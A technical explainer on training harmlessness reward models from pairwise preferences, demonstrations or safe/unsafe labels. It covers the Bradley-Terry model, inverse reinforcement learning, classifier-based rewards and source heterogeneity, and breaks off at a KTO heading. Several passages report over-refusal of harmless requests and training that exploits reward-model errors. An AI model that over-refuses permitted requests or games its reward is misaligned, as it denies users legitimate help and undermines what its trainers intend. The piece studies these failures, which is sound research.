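# Learning Harmlessness Rewards from Single Responses or from Pairwise Preferences

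## Reward models, harmlessness and the two kinds of data

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train large language models in qualities that nobody can write down as a formula. One such quality is harmlessness, which means not giving dangerous, abusive or otherwise injurious responses. A reward model learns what counts as good from human or automated judgements, which come in two main kinds. In a pairwise preference, a judge picks the better of two responses, normally to the same prompt. Single responses instead serve as examples of approved behaviour or carry a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Most developers work with pairs. Researchers have also tried to infer harmlessness from single responses, but when they compare the two approaches, they often change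 other things besides the kind of data.

### How a reward model steers a language model

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model. The developer takes a pretrained language model, adds an output layer that returns a score for the whole text, and fits the model to the judgements. In reinforcement learning, a language model then writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

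A reward model makes mistakes, and long training tends to exploit them. Developers therefore usually add a penalty. They keep a copy of the language model from which training starts, the reference model, and subtract from the reward a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for responses have moved from those of the reference model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, used

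total reward = reward-model score − 0.001 × KL divergence.

The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points, and the team thought it might be unnecessary. They did see over-optimisation, however. When they fitted two reward models to separate halves of their data and trained a language model against one of them, the two reward models' scores agreed early on, but the unused one later gave lower scores.

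Best-of-N sampling needs no further training of the language model. The developer generates N responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. This also moves the output away from the reference model, but only slowly as N grows. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists an upper bound on the KL divergence of log N − 1 + 1/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16. What counts as a good reward model depends on whether it is used for best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, yet can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. An experiment that grades reward models by best-of-N sampling therefore mainly tests how well they rank responses, and the model that does best may not be the better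 one for reinforcement learning.

### Why harmlessness often has its own score

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict on the same prompt. Bai and colleagues collected separate data for each. In one task, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about the second quality would have scored at chance, so the two standards must often rank the same responses in opposite orders.

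Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on the public version of the same data, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. In tests where refusal was the right response, the harmlessness-only models ranked it first 98.7% of the time. When a prompt looked dangerous but deserved an answer, they ranked the answer first 5.8% of the time. Training with such a model would reward over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

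It is less clear whether one model can learn both standards. On harmlessness tasks, Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models correctly judged, on average, only 62% of the pairs that at least one single-purpose model had judged correctly. On helpfulness tasks, the figure was 57%. This is a strict measure, because two models with opposite leanings will between them get most pairs right. The models were also small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Bai and colleagues, who used models with up to 52 billion parameters, found that mixed training worked, and that larger reward models improved on both qualities at once and depended less on the proportions of the two kinds of data.

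Even so, their early chatbots overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, for instance recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team thought this happened because flat refusals are easy to learn and already score very well on harmlessness, while helpfulness takes longer to learn. Their data made this worse because the crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the conversations contained few examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request.

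Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness let a developer decide how to trade one against the other. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm, then maximise the reward while holding the expected cost under a limit. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes rewards on harmful prompts from a safety classifier and rewards on benign prompts from a different model that detects refusals.

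### One harmful prompt in four formats

Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict with the prompt "How to become a serial killer". Response A refuses and points to the legal risks, while Response B gives a complete, well-structured answer. The same material can enter a dataset in four forms.

| Format | What the dataset keeps | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked pair | The prompt, A and B, with A marked less harmful | Read both and chose |
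| Labelled responses | A: safe. B: unsafe | Judged each response alone |
| Scored response | B with a number, say 1 out of 5 | Graded B alone |
| Demonstration | The prompt and A | Wrote or approved A |

A ranked pair does not record whether either response is acceptable. The entry would look the same if A were a vaguer set of instructions for murder. The ranking also depends on the criterion, since the annotators would rank B first on helpfulness. In the harm data from *Safe RLHF*, the "winning" response is the more harmful one, because the cost model's output has to rise with harm.

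Annotators for that dataset check each response against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They label the two responses independently, so both can be safe or both unsafe. A score can also show how safe a response is, and it need not come from a person. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* uses the probabilities from a safety classifier, such as IBM's Granite Guardian, directly as rewards.

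The demonstration contains the least information of the four. It has a refusal that someone approved of but no rejected response to compare it with, so the reward model's designer has to assume what the refusal was better than.

### From pairs to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

To turn rankings into numbers, most developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that sports analysts have used to rate teams from match results. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses. The model assumes that

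P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's reward increases relative to the other response's. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the judge's actual choice.

Suppose the reward model gives the refusal A a harmlessness score of 2.0 and the compliant response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is about 0.82. The loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, if the judge chooses A, and about 1.70 if the judge chooses B. Training then moves the two scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not occur, which is 0.18 if the judge chooses A and 0.82 if the judge chooses B. Adding ten points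 to both scores would change none of these figures. A prompt-only term, meaning a part of the reward that is the same for every response to a prompt, therefore does not affect the loss.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model in this way as logistic regression on reward differences. The method makes stronger assumptions than its simple formula suggests, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) list in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*: each response has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows a standard logistic distribution. There is reason to be cautious about these assumptions, since Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

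Unlike a team in a sports league, a response in a preference dataset also typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by users' votes, where 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times. No method could estimate a response's value from a single result, so a reward model predicts it from features of the text that the response shares with others. The model can therefore score responses that no judge has seen, but its scores can also depend on the wrong features.

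### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes observed behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns behaviour from it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. According to an entry on the online forum LessWrong, one of his motives was that the reward functions of humans and animals can't be observed directly. Another was apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a task by watching someone who can do it.

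Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first methods and identified the central difficulty, which they called degeneracy, that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell picked a reward that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead computed a probability distribution over reward functions.

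*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proved that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own unknown standard, without recovering that standard. This guarantee is more useful for training an apprentice than for building a harmlessness score, because it covers the learner's behaviour but not whether the inferred reward would correctly grade other responses.

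IRL also differs from imitation. Fine-tuning a language model on a thousand refusals trains it to imitate them. IRL would use the same refusals to fit a reward that would lead a model maximising it to produce such refusals, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in their survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*.

Learning from labels is not IRL under the strict definition. A refusal that an expert wrote is behaviour, while an "unsafe" label or a ranking is a direct judgement on someone else's behaviour. Sun and van der Schaar use the term more broadly and count RLHF with pairwise preferences as IRL, because it also infers an underlying objective from human feedback.

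Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide the best argument for the broad view. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which options with a higher reward are exponentially more likely:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of choice) / sum over all options of exp(β × reward of option).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are everything the person could have done, which for a written refusal means every possible response. A label of +1 or −1 is harder to interpret as a choice. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish relative to their expectations, and therefore treat +1 as choosing the behaviour shown and −1 as choosing the behaviour the person expected. Under this interpretation,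 labelling a response "unsafe" means that it was worse than the person expected.

The mathematics unifies the formats, but it requires a set of options the person chose from, which has to be assumed for demonstrations and labels because nobody observes it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong assumption can lead to a worse inference, and that their scheme will not fit every type of feedback. Interpreting a label as a comparison with what the annotator expected seems a poor fit for the *Safe RLHF* labels in particular. An annotator who works through 14 categories of harm is applying a fixed standard, and could mark a response unsafe even if it was exactly what they had expected.

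### What else changes when the data changes

If a company fits one reward model to refusals written by its safety staff and another to crowdworkers' rankings of chatbot responses, and the first works better, the use of demonstrations rather than rankings may not be the reason. The two models also differ in their training loss, in the effort put into the data and in who wrote the responses, and any of these could explain the result.

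The same data can be used with different losses. A pairwise loss depends on the difference between two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss is computed on each response separately. Sun and colleagues split every ranked pair into two independent examples, labeling the winner positive and the loser negative. They trained an ordinary classifier on these examples and used its log-odds as the reward. They argue that a reward model need not reproduce the Bradley-Terry probabilities, because selecting good responses requires only the right order. Their experiment provides some evidence about losses but very little about safety labels, because "positive" here means only that a response won its comparison, even if it was just the milder of two harmful responses.

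The form in which people give their judgements affects how much data they can provide for the same effort. If nobody reads a response twice, a thousand readings yield a thousand single-response labels but only five hundred pairs. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, describes ratings, rankings and up-or-down votes, and reports that in practice almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings. Demonstrations, where people write the answers themselves, are reputed to be more work, since it is easier to judge a good answer than to write one. That argument is weaker for harmlessness, where Bai and colleagues thought that a sentence like "I can't answer that" would probably be enough for a very good score. Which form teaches more may also depend on timing. In small simulated environments, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best early on, and comparisons were better once the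 learner had a rough estimate of the reward.

*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the rejected response in a pair may come from the same model as the chosen one, an earlier version of that model, a deliberately adversarial generator or human writers. If the good responses come from one source and the bad ones from another, which is called heterogeneity, the reward model can distinguish them by source without learning anything about harm. An unfamiliar source can also cause scoring errors. Bai and colleagues trained their reward models only on text from language models, then tested them on two human-written answers to a question about US presidential elections. The models scored a polished answer with subtle errors much higher than an honest admission of ignorance, and the team suspected that the unfamiliar source was part of the reason.

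Demonstrations are especially prone to heterogeneity because they come without negative examples. The developer has to get those elsewhere, most obviously from the language model being trained. The reward model is then trained on refusals written by staff and negative examples written by a language model. Ranked pairs avoid this problem when the same model wrote both responses.

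## Inferring a reward from approved responses alone

A set of demonstrations contains no rejected responses, so researchers infer a reward from which responses the demonstrators give more often than a reference language model does. If a company's staff refuse bomb-making requests much more often than the model does, refusing gets a high reward. If the staff and the model behave identically, researchers can't infer any preference from the demonstrations.

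### The log-ratio formula

The derivation assumes that the demonstrator behaves as if maximising the usual RLHF objective, which is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the reference model gives response y to prompt x, and π_demo(y|x) for the demonstrator's probability. The behaviour that maximises the objective is

π_demo(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

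where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the maximum because, for any behaviour π, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_demo. Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π_demo and positive otherwise. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π_demo(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

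The last term depends only on the prompt. Apart from that term, the reward of a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the demonstrator's probability of giving it and the reference model's. A large β here means that the demonstrator stays close to the reference model, whereas in the choice model of Jeon and colleagues it meant that the person strongly favors higher-reward choices.

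Suppose a harmful prompt allows three kinds of response, and β is 1.

| Response | Reference model | Demonstrator | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Refuse | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.67 | 0.98 |
| Deflect | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.29 |

Refusing scores 3.28 points more than complying. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would therefore prefer the refusal to compliance with probability 0.96 and to the deflection with probability 0.78. These predictions come from demonstrations alone, without anyone comparing two responses. But they depend on β, which cannot be inferred from the demonstrations. If β is 0.5, all the score differences halve, and the 0.96 falls to 0.84.

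The assumption about the demonstrator is convenient but false, because staff who write refusals do not start from a language model and are not penalized for departing from it. Yet the inferred reward depends on which reference model the developer picks. If the reference model in the example had already complied 5% of the time, refused 80% and deflected 15%, the same demonstrations would have given three log ratios of zero. The inferred reward would then be the same for all three responses, even though the staff disapproved of compliance just as much as before.

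In practice, a dataset usually has only one demonstration per prompt, which is too few to estimate a probability such as 0.80. The developer therefore needs a model that generalises across prompts, and the methods below differ mainly in how they build it.

### Why fine-tuning is imitation, and what a reward adds

Developers most often use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which reinforcement learning researchers call behaviour cloning. Training raises the language model's probability of producing each token (a word or fragment of a word) in an approved response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrator's distribution to the model's. In the example, perfect fine-tuning would raise the model's probability of refusing from 0.30 to 0.80 and no further. The trained model acts like the demonstrator but doesn't provide a separate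 score for anyone else's responses.

A cloned model is trained only on text that the demonstrator wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. In their survey, Sun and van der Schaar cite a theorem that the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the response's length. If the learner can ask the expert about its own attempts, the bound grows only in proportion to length. With an error rate of one in a thousand per token and a response of 100 tokens, the part of the bound that grows with length is 10 mistakes for the cloned model and 0.1 for the learner that can ask. A learner with a fixed set of demonstrations can't ask about new attempts, but IRL can at least let it generate attempts and learn from how they differ from the demonstrations. IRL's advantage is probably smaller for refusals, which tend to be short.

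The line between imitation and IRL is less sharp than this suggests. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, token-level SFT is equivalent to an existing IRL objective called inverse soft-Q learning, and recovers a reward for every token from the fine-tuned model. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, give a simpler version for whole responses:

r(x,y) = log π_SFT(y|x) − log π_0(y|x),

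where π_0 is the initial model and π_SFT the same model after fine-tuning. This is the log-ratio formula with the fine-tuned model in the demonstrator's place. Fine-tuning therefore produces a reward as a by-product, but computing it means running two language models on every response. Sun and van der Schaar put the memory cost at about three times that of a separate reward model.

A developer with an explicit reward can apply it to text from any source, for instance to filter a model's answers before users see them. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learned reward for reasoning that can be used for further training, for reranking candidate answers and for finding the step where an argument went wrong. A reward can also help a model outperform its demonstrators. If the fine-tuned model in the example matches the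 staff exactly, best-of-N sampling with N = 2 raises refusals from 80% to 96% and cuts compliance from 5% to 0.25%.

That is an improvement if the 15% of responses in which staff deflected instead of refusing were mistakes, which selection corrects. But if those deflections were tactful replies to users in distress, selection removes most of them, and the reward model has turned a tendency to refuse into over-refusal.

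### Maximum likelihood with the model's own responses

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, note that developers routinely build reward models from preference data but not from demonstrations, although these approved responses also express what people want. They formulate learning a reward from demonstrations as a problem with two levels. On the lower level, a language model maximises the current reward minus β times its divergence from the reference model. On the upper level, training adjusts the reward so that this language model makes the demonstrations as probable as possible.

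Solved literally, this would mean retraining the language model after every small change to the reward. The closed form for π_demo offers a way around that. With it, the log-probability of a demonstration y becomes, apart from a constant,

r(x,y)/β − log Z(x).

Raising the score of the demonstration increases the first part. Raising every response's score by the same amount achieves nothing, because log Z(x) rises just as much. Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which no computer can carry out, but its logarithm equals the highest value that any language model π can reach on expected reward divided by β, minus the KL divergence from the reference model. Li and colleagues substitute this and obtain a minimax problem:

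maximise over r, minimise over π: the average of (r(x,y) − r(x,ỹ))/β + KL(π‖π_ref),

where ỹ is a response sampled from π. The language model moves towards responses with high scores while staying near the reference model, and the reward model widens the gap between the demonstration's score and the sampled response's score. The reward difference looks like the one in the Bradley-Terry model, except that no judge has read ỹ.

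Each update raises the score of a demonstration and lowers the score of a sampled response. In the three-response example, let all scores start at zero, so that the language model starts out identical to the reference model. The average push on each score is then the demonstrator's probability minus the model's:

- refuse: 0.80 − 0.30 = +0.50
- comply: 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45
- deflect: 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05

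As the scores move, the language model shifts towards refusing and the pushes shrink, reaching zero when the model's probabilities match the demonstrator's. If the three scores can move freely, they end at 1.52, −1.77 and 0.25, which are the log ratios from the table with 0.54 added to each. Deflecting now has a positive score instead of a negative one, but the sign is not meaningful because the added 0.54 is a prompt-only term.

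Training lowers the score of each sampled response ỹ, even though no one has rejected it. Refusals make up 30% of the reference model's responses, so training sometimes lowers their scores too. This does no lasting damage on average, because refusals are more common among the demonstrations, but it makes individual updates noisy. When a sampled response is better than the demonstration, the update favours the worse response.

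Li and colleagues turn the minimax problem into two algorithms. The first, Reward-learning Fine-Tune (RFT), trains a separate reward model on demonstrations and sampled responses, updates the language model with reinforcement learning, then samples new responses and repeats. In their experiments, they found one round sufficient, and they trained the reward model on the whole dataset before updating the language model. RFT requires about as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

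The implicit version, IRFT, replaces the separate reward model with the log ratio between the language model's and the reference model's probabilities for a response, so each training step makes the demonstration more likely and the sampled response less likely. If the developer samples responses only once, at the start, IRFT is the same as self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues had earlier derived from a two-player game. Li and colleagues prove that both of their algorithms converge to a stationary point, where the average update is zero, but acknowledge that it is unclear what language model this gives.

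Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, make the contrast explicit. They pair each demonstration with a response from the current language model, label the demonstration as the winner, and train the reward model on these "synthetic" preference pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Training therefore still contrasts two responses, even though the collected data contains no human comparisons. A fixed rule decides which response loses, whereas in ordinary preference data a judge decides.

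The two-level formulation and SFT both maximise the probability of the demonstrations, and their results differ only when something restricts the reward. A reward that can take any value can lead to any distribution over the responses that the reference model might give, so the best-fitting reward reproduces SFT's result exactly and the two-level formulation gains nothing. Li and colleagues illustrate the effect of a restriction with three equally likely responses, of which the data contain only the third. SFT moves all the probability to that response. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, and R/β is 2, the IRL solution gives it 0.79 and leaves about 0.11 for each of the others. As R increases, the IRL solution approaches SFT's.

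In practice, the reward model's limited size and training time also restrict the reward. On Anthropic's data, Li and colleagues found a difference that does not follow from the algebra alone. Their methods made approved responses more likely than rejected ones the model had never seen, while SFT made the rejected ones more likely.

### A classifier whose output is the reward

Sun and van der Schaar reach a similar result by a different argument. SFT minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the model, which heavily penalises a model for giving very low probability to any response the demonstrator gives. A model that cannot match the demonstrator exactly will therefore spread its probability widely, including over responses the demonstrator would never give. The reverse divergence, from the model to the demonstrator, penalises such responses and favours a model that concentrates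 on a few responses the demonstrator often gives. Minimising it requires the demonstrator's probability for responses the model generated, which is unknown for human writers.

A classifier can estimate the missing quantity. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs the probability D that the response came from the demonstrations and not from the language model. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier outputs

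D(x,y) = π_demo(y|x) / (π_demo(y|x) + π(y|x)),

where π is the language model that supplied the negative examples. The reward is the classifier's logit, log D − log(1 − D), which works out as log(π_demo/π).

If the negatives come from the reference model in the example, the best classifier puts the probability that a refusal is a demonstration at 0.80/(0.80 + 0.30), or about 0.73. The probability is 0.09 for a compliant response and 0.43 for a deflection. The corresponding logits are 0.98, −2.30 and −0.29, which equal the log ratios in the table. The classifier trains on each response separately, so its loss is pointwise, while Zeng and colleagues' loss is pairwise. With the same positives and negatives, a sufficiently flexible model would learn the same reward differences under either loss.

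The logit has no unknown prompt-only term, and the only reason is that each prompt has one positive and one negative example. It is still not an absolute measure of harmlessness, because a refusal scores above zero if demonstrators give it more often than the model does, whether or not it is safe. The labels record only where a response came from, unlike in Sun, Shen and Ton's classifier, where they recorded which response won a comparison.

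The adversarial form of this method alternates between training the language model against the classifier and training the classifier on the language model's new responses. This is unstable and takes a lot of compute for large language models. The score also changes meaning during training. As the language model approaches the demonstrator, π approaches π_demo, and the logit of every response tends to zero. If training succeeds, the final classifier therefore gives a refusal and a recipe for explosives nearly the same score.

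Sun and van der Schaar therefore train the classifier only once, on fixed sets of responses. They fine-tune the initial model on the demonstrations, generate one response per prompt with the initial model and one with the fine-tuned model, and train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's training data does not include the demonstrations themselves. The trained classifier then serves as the reward model for best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning.

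### A Bayesian method without sampled negatives

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) generate no responses in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*. Like Ramachandran and Amir, they infer a probability distribution over rewards. Their method for demonstrations, AVA-d, gives a reward to every token instead of one score to the finished response.

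The model is a transformer with two outputs at each step. The first is a Q-value for each possible next token, which estimates the total reward to come if the model chooses that token. A softmax turns the Q-values into probabilities, so this output is also a language model. The second is a reward distribution, a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation, for the token actually chosen. For each token of a demonstration, training maximises

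log P(token) − KL(reward distribution‖prior) + λ × log q(Q_now − γ × Q_next),

where q is the density of the reward distribution, γ discounts later rewards and λ sets the weight of the last term.

The likelihood term, log P(token), makes the demonstrated token more probable and is identical to the SFT objective. The prior term keeps the reward distribution near a distribution chosen in advance, so a few examples cannot produce extreme rewards. The temporal-difference term makes the two outputs consistent with each other. If the total reward to come is 2.0 before a token and 1.4 after it, with no discounting, the token's reward must be 0.6, and the reward distribution should make 0.6 likely.

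Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, λ is 1, and the reward distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5. The temporal-difference term pulls the reward distribution's mean towards 0.6 and the prior term pulls it towards 0, so the best compromise is 0.48. A narrower reward distribution would put the mean closer to 0.6. For reinforcement learning, Cai and colleagues add up the mean rewards of all the tokens in a response.

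AVA-d still involves contrast, but only between tokens. Making "can't" more probable after "I" makes every other next word less probable. Training never contrasts a whole harmful response with a whole harmless one, and it applies the reward output only to approved text. None of the three terms forces the reward for a harmful response to be low.

Training the Q-values without constraints could make the reward uninformative. Adding the same amount to all the Q-values at one step leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so training could set these amounts to make every demonstrated token's reward equal the prior's mean without reducing the likelihood. When Cai and colleagues start from a pretrained model, they define Q-values as normalised log-probabilities, which rules out these shifts. The reward of an unapproved response still depends on how the model generalises from approved ones.

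AVA-d reward models reportedly picked the chosen response over the rejected one about as often as Bradley-Terry models did. On five of the six tests, however, AVA-d's accuracy was the same to two decimal places as that of a variant whose training compared the rewards of chosen and rejected responses. Unless that is a coincidence, the figures may not show how well a reward can be learned from approved responses alone.

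### When the reward model recognises the author

Methods that compare demonstrations with sampled negatives are vulnerable to heterogeneity, which means that the responses come from different sources and a reward model can distinguish them by who wrote them. In Sun and van der Schaar's harmlessness experiment, GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and the initial model was the much weaker GPT-2, so the two differed in many ways besides safety.

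They compare three ways of choosing the examples. Init-Demo uses demonstrations as positives and the initial model's responses as negatives. SFT-Demo uses the same positives but takes its negatives from the fine-tuned model. Init-SFT, the remedy they recommend, uses the fine-tuned model's responses as positives and the initial model's as negatives.

Extending the example shows why the choice matters. Suppose staff thank the user for the question in 90% of their responses, the initial model does so in 10% and the fine-tuned model in 30%, regardless of what else the response contains. Suppose also that the fine-tuned model has learned to comply, refuse and deflect exactly as often as the staff. The log ratio for courtesy then adds to the log ratio for content.

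| Reward model | Positives | Negatives | Courteous compliance | Curt refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Init-Demo | Demonstrations | Initial model | −0.11 | −1.22 |
| SFT-Demo | Demonstrations | Fine-tuned model | 1.10 | −1.95 |
| Init-SFT | Fine-tuned model | Initial model | −1.20 | 0.73 |

The Init-Demo reward model ranks polite instructions for murder above a blunt refusal, because courtesy distinguishes the staff's responses from the initial model's more reliably than refusal does. SFT-Demo is worse because the fine-tuned model already refuses as often as the staff, so the score measures only courtesy. Only Init-SFT ranks the refusal first. It compares responses from the same model before and after fine-tuning, which differ mainly in what fine-tuning changed.

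Another reason Sun and van der Schaar give for preferring Init-SFT is that, unlike Init-Demo, it is trained on responses from the fine-tuned model, which are the kind the reward model has to choose among in use. Init-SFT did best of the three in their tests.

The remedy works in the example because we assumed that fine-tuning transferred the staff's judgement fully and their courtesy only in part. If the fine-tuned model had thanked users as often as the staff did, Init-SFT would have given the same scores as Init-Demo. Sun and van der Schaar have in mind a small model that cannot fully imitate a stronger author. A more capable model may copy the author's habits along with the harmlessness, and a stock phrase is probably easier to learn than a judgement about which requests are dangerous. Init-SFT also misses whatever fine-tuning failed to teach. If the fine-tuned model still complies with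 a certain kind of harmful request as often as before, the reward model gets no training signal to penalise that compliance, even if the demonstrations contained the right refusals.

Zeng and colleagues' method is close to SFT-Demo, since they start from a fine-tuned model and contrast its responses with the demonstrations. Their reward model became more accurate in every category of a public benchmark except safety, where it became less accurate. Their demonstrations were general conversations, which may explain the drop just as well as heterogeneity does. The result shows that SFT-Demo need not fail in every category, and that a reward model's average score can improve while it gets worse at judging harm.

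Another possible defence is to restrict the classifier's inputs. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) train a lightweight classifier to separate demonstrations from the model's own responses using only a small set of features of each response. They chose this design to make the reward interpretable, but it could also help against heterogeneity, because a classifier with no feature for courtesy cannot reward courtesy directly. A feature such as length could still indicate who wrote the response, and applying the method to harmlessness would require finding a few features that capture whether a response is dangerous.

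## Learning a reward from responses labelled safe or unsafe

Demonstrations don't show what a bad response looks like. When annotators label individual responses as safe or unsafe, they provide examples of both, and an ordinary classifier can learn from them. A score above zero means a response is probably safe, and a score below zero means it is probably unsafe. Rankings alone cannot provide this threshold. But the threshold shifts with the annotators' standards and the mix of examples, and these shifts cause most of the practical problems with labels.

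### The classifier's logit as a reward

Write r(x,y) for the classifier's score, and let s be +1 if the annotator called the response safe and −1 if unsafe. The model assumes that

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(x,y))),

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label:

loss = log(1 + exp(−s × r(x,y))).

This is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, with one response's score in place of the difference between two. Rearranging gives r = log(P(safe)/P(unsafe)), so the score is the classifier's logit. A refusal with a score of 2.0 has a predicted 0.88 probability of being labelled safe. The loss is 0.13 if the annotator labels it safe and 2.13 if the annotator labels it unsafe. Adding ten points to every score would leave a Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but here it would make the loss on every "unsafe" label extremely large. The labels therefore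 fix the level of the scores as well as the differences between them.

The absolute level of the reward is useful in best-of-N sampling. If a developer samples sixteen responses and all of them score below zero, the developer can discard them and send a stock refusal. With a reward model trained only on rankings, the developer would pick the least harmful of the sixteen, and its score would not show that it was still harmful.

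A score of zero means that these annotators would be as likely to call the response safe as unsafe, given the mix of examples in the training data. The score is a logit, so by Bayes' rule it is the sum of two parts. The first is the log of the ratio between how common such a response is among the safe examples and how common it is among the unsafe ones. The second is log(number safe/number unsafe). For a response equally common in both classes, the first part is zero, so the response would score 2.94 if 95% of the examples are safe and zero if the classes are balanced.

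Some developers use the probability instead of the logit. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the last six layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 labelled responses and used the predicted probability of harm as a cost. This limits costs to between 0 and 1, so the costs of very safe responses differ very little. For example, harm logits of −5 and −8 become 0.007 and 0.0003. This may be an advantage, because making an already safe answer more cautious barely lowers its cost.

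### Regression on ratings

If annotators rate responses on a scale, the reward model can predict the rating. The usual loss is the squared error, (r(x,y) − rating)², so predicting 3.1 for a response rated 4 gives a loss of 0.81. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes reward models trained this way on ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but not for harm.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared regression with Bradley-Terry training on matched data. Annotators rated both responses to a prompt, then chose between them and said how much better the winner was. The team trained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on each kind of judgement and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of ranked pairs. Its safety category pairs refusals with compliant answers to unsafe requests.

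| Training | All categories (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, with a margin for strength of preference | 91.5 | 94.6 |
| Regression first, then Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | 93.7 | 94.3 |

Regression beat plain Bradley-Terry training by four points on safety, but the gap disappeared once the pairwise loss included the strength of each preference. Ratings may have helped here only because they record how much better one response is. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison with many base models, and regression won by a large margin. In both studies, the Bradley-Terry data left out pairs in which annotators preferred neither response, so the two methods were trained on slightly different examples.

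Ratings also lose information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. A safe/unsafe label is even coarser and probably hides more of these preferences.

### Training the language model directly: KTO

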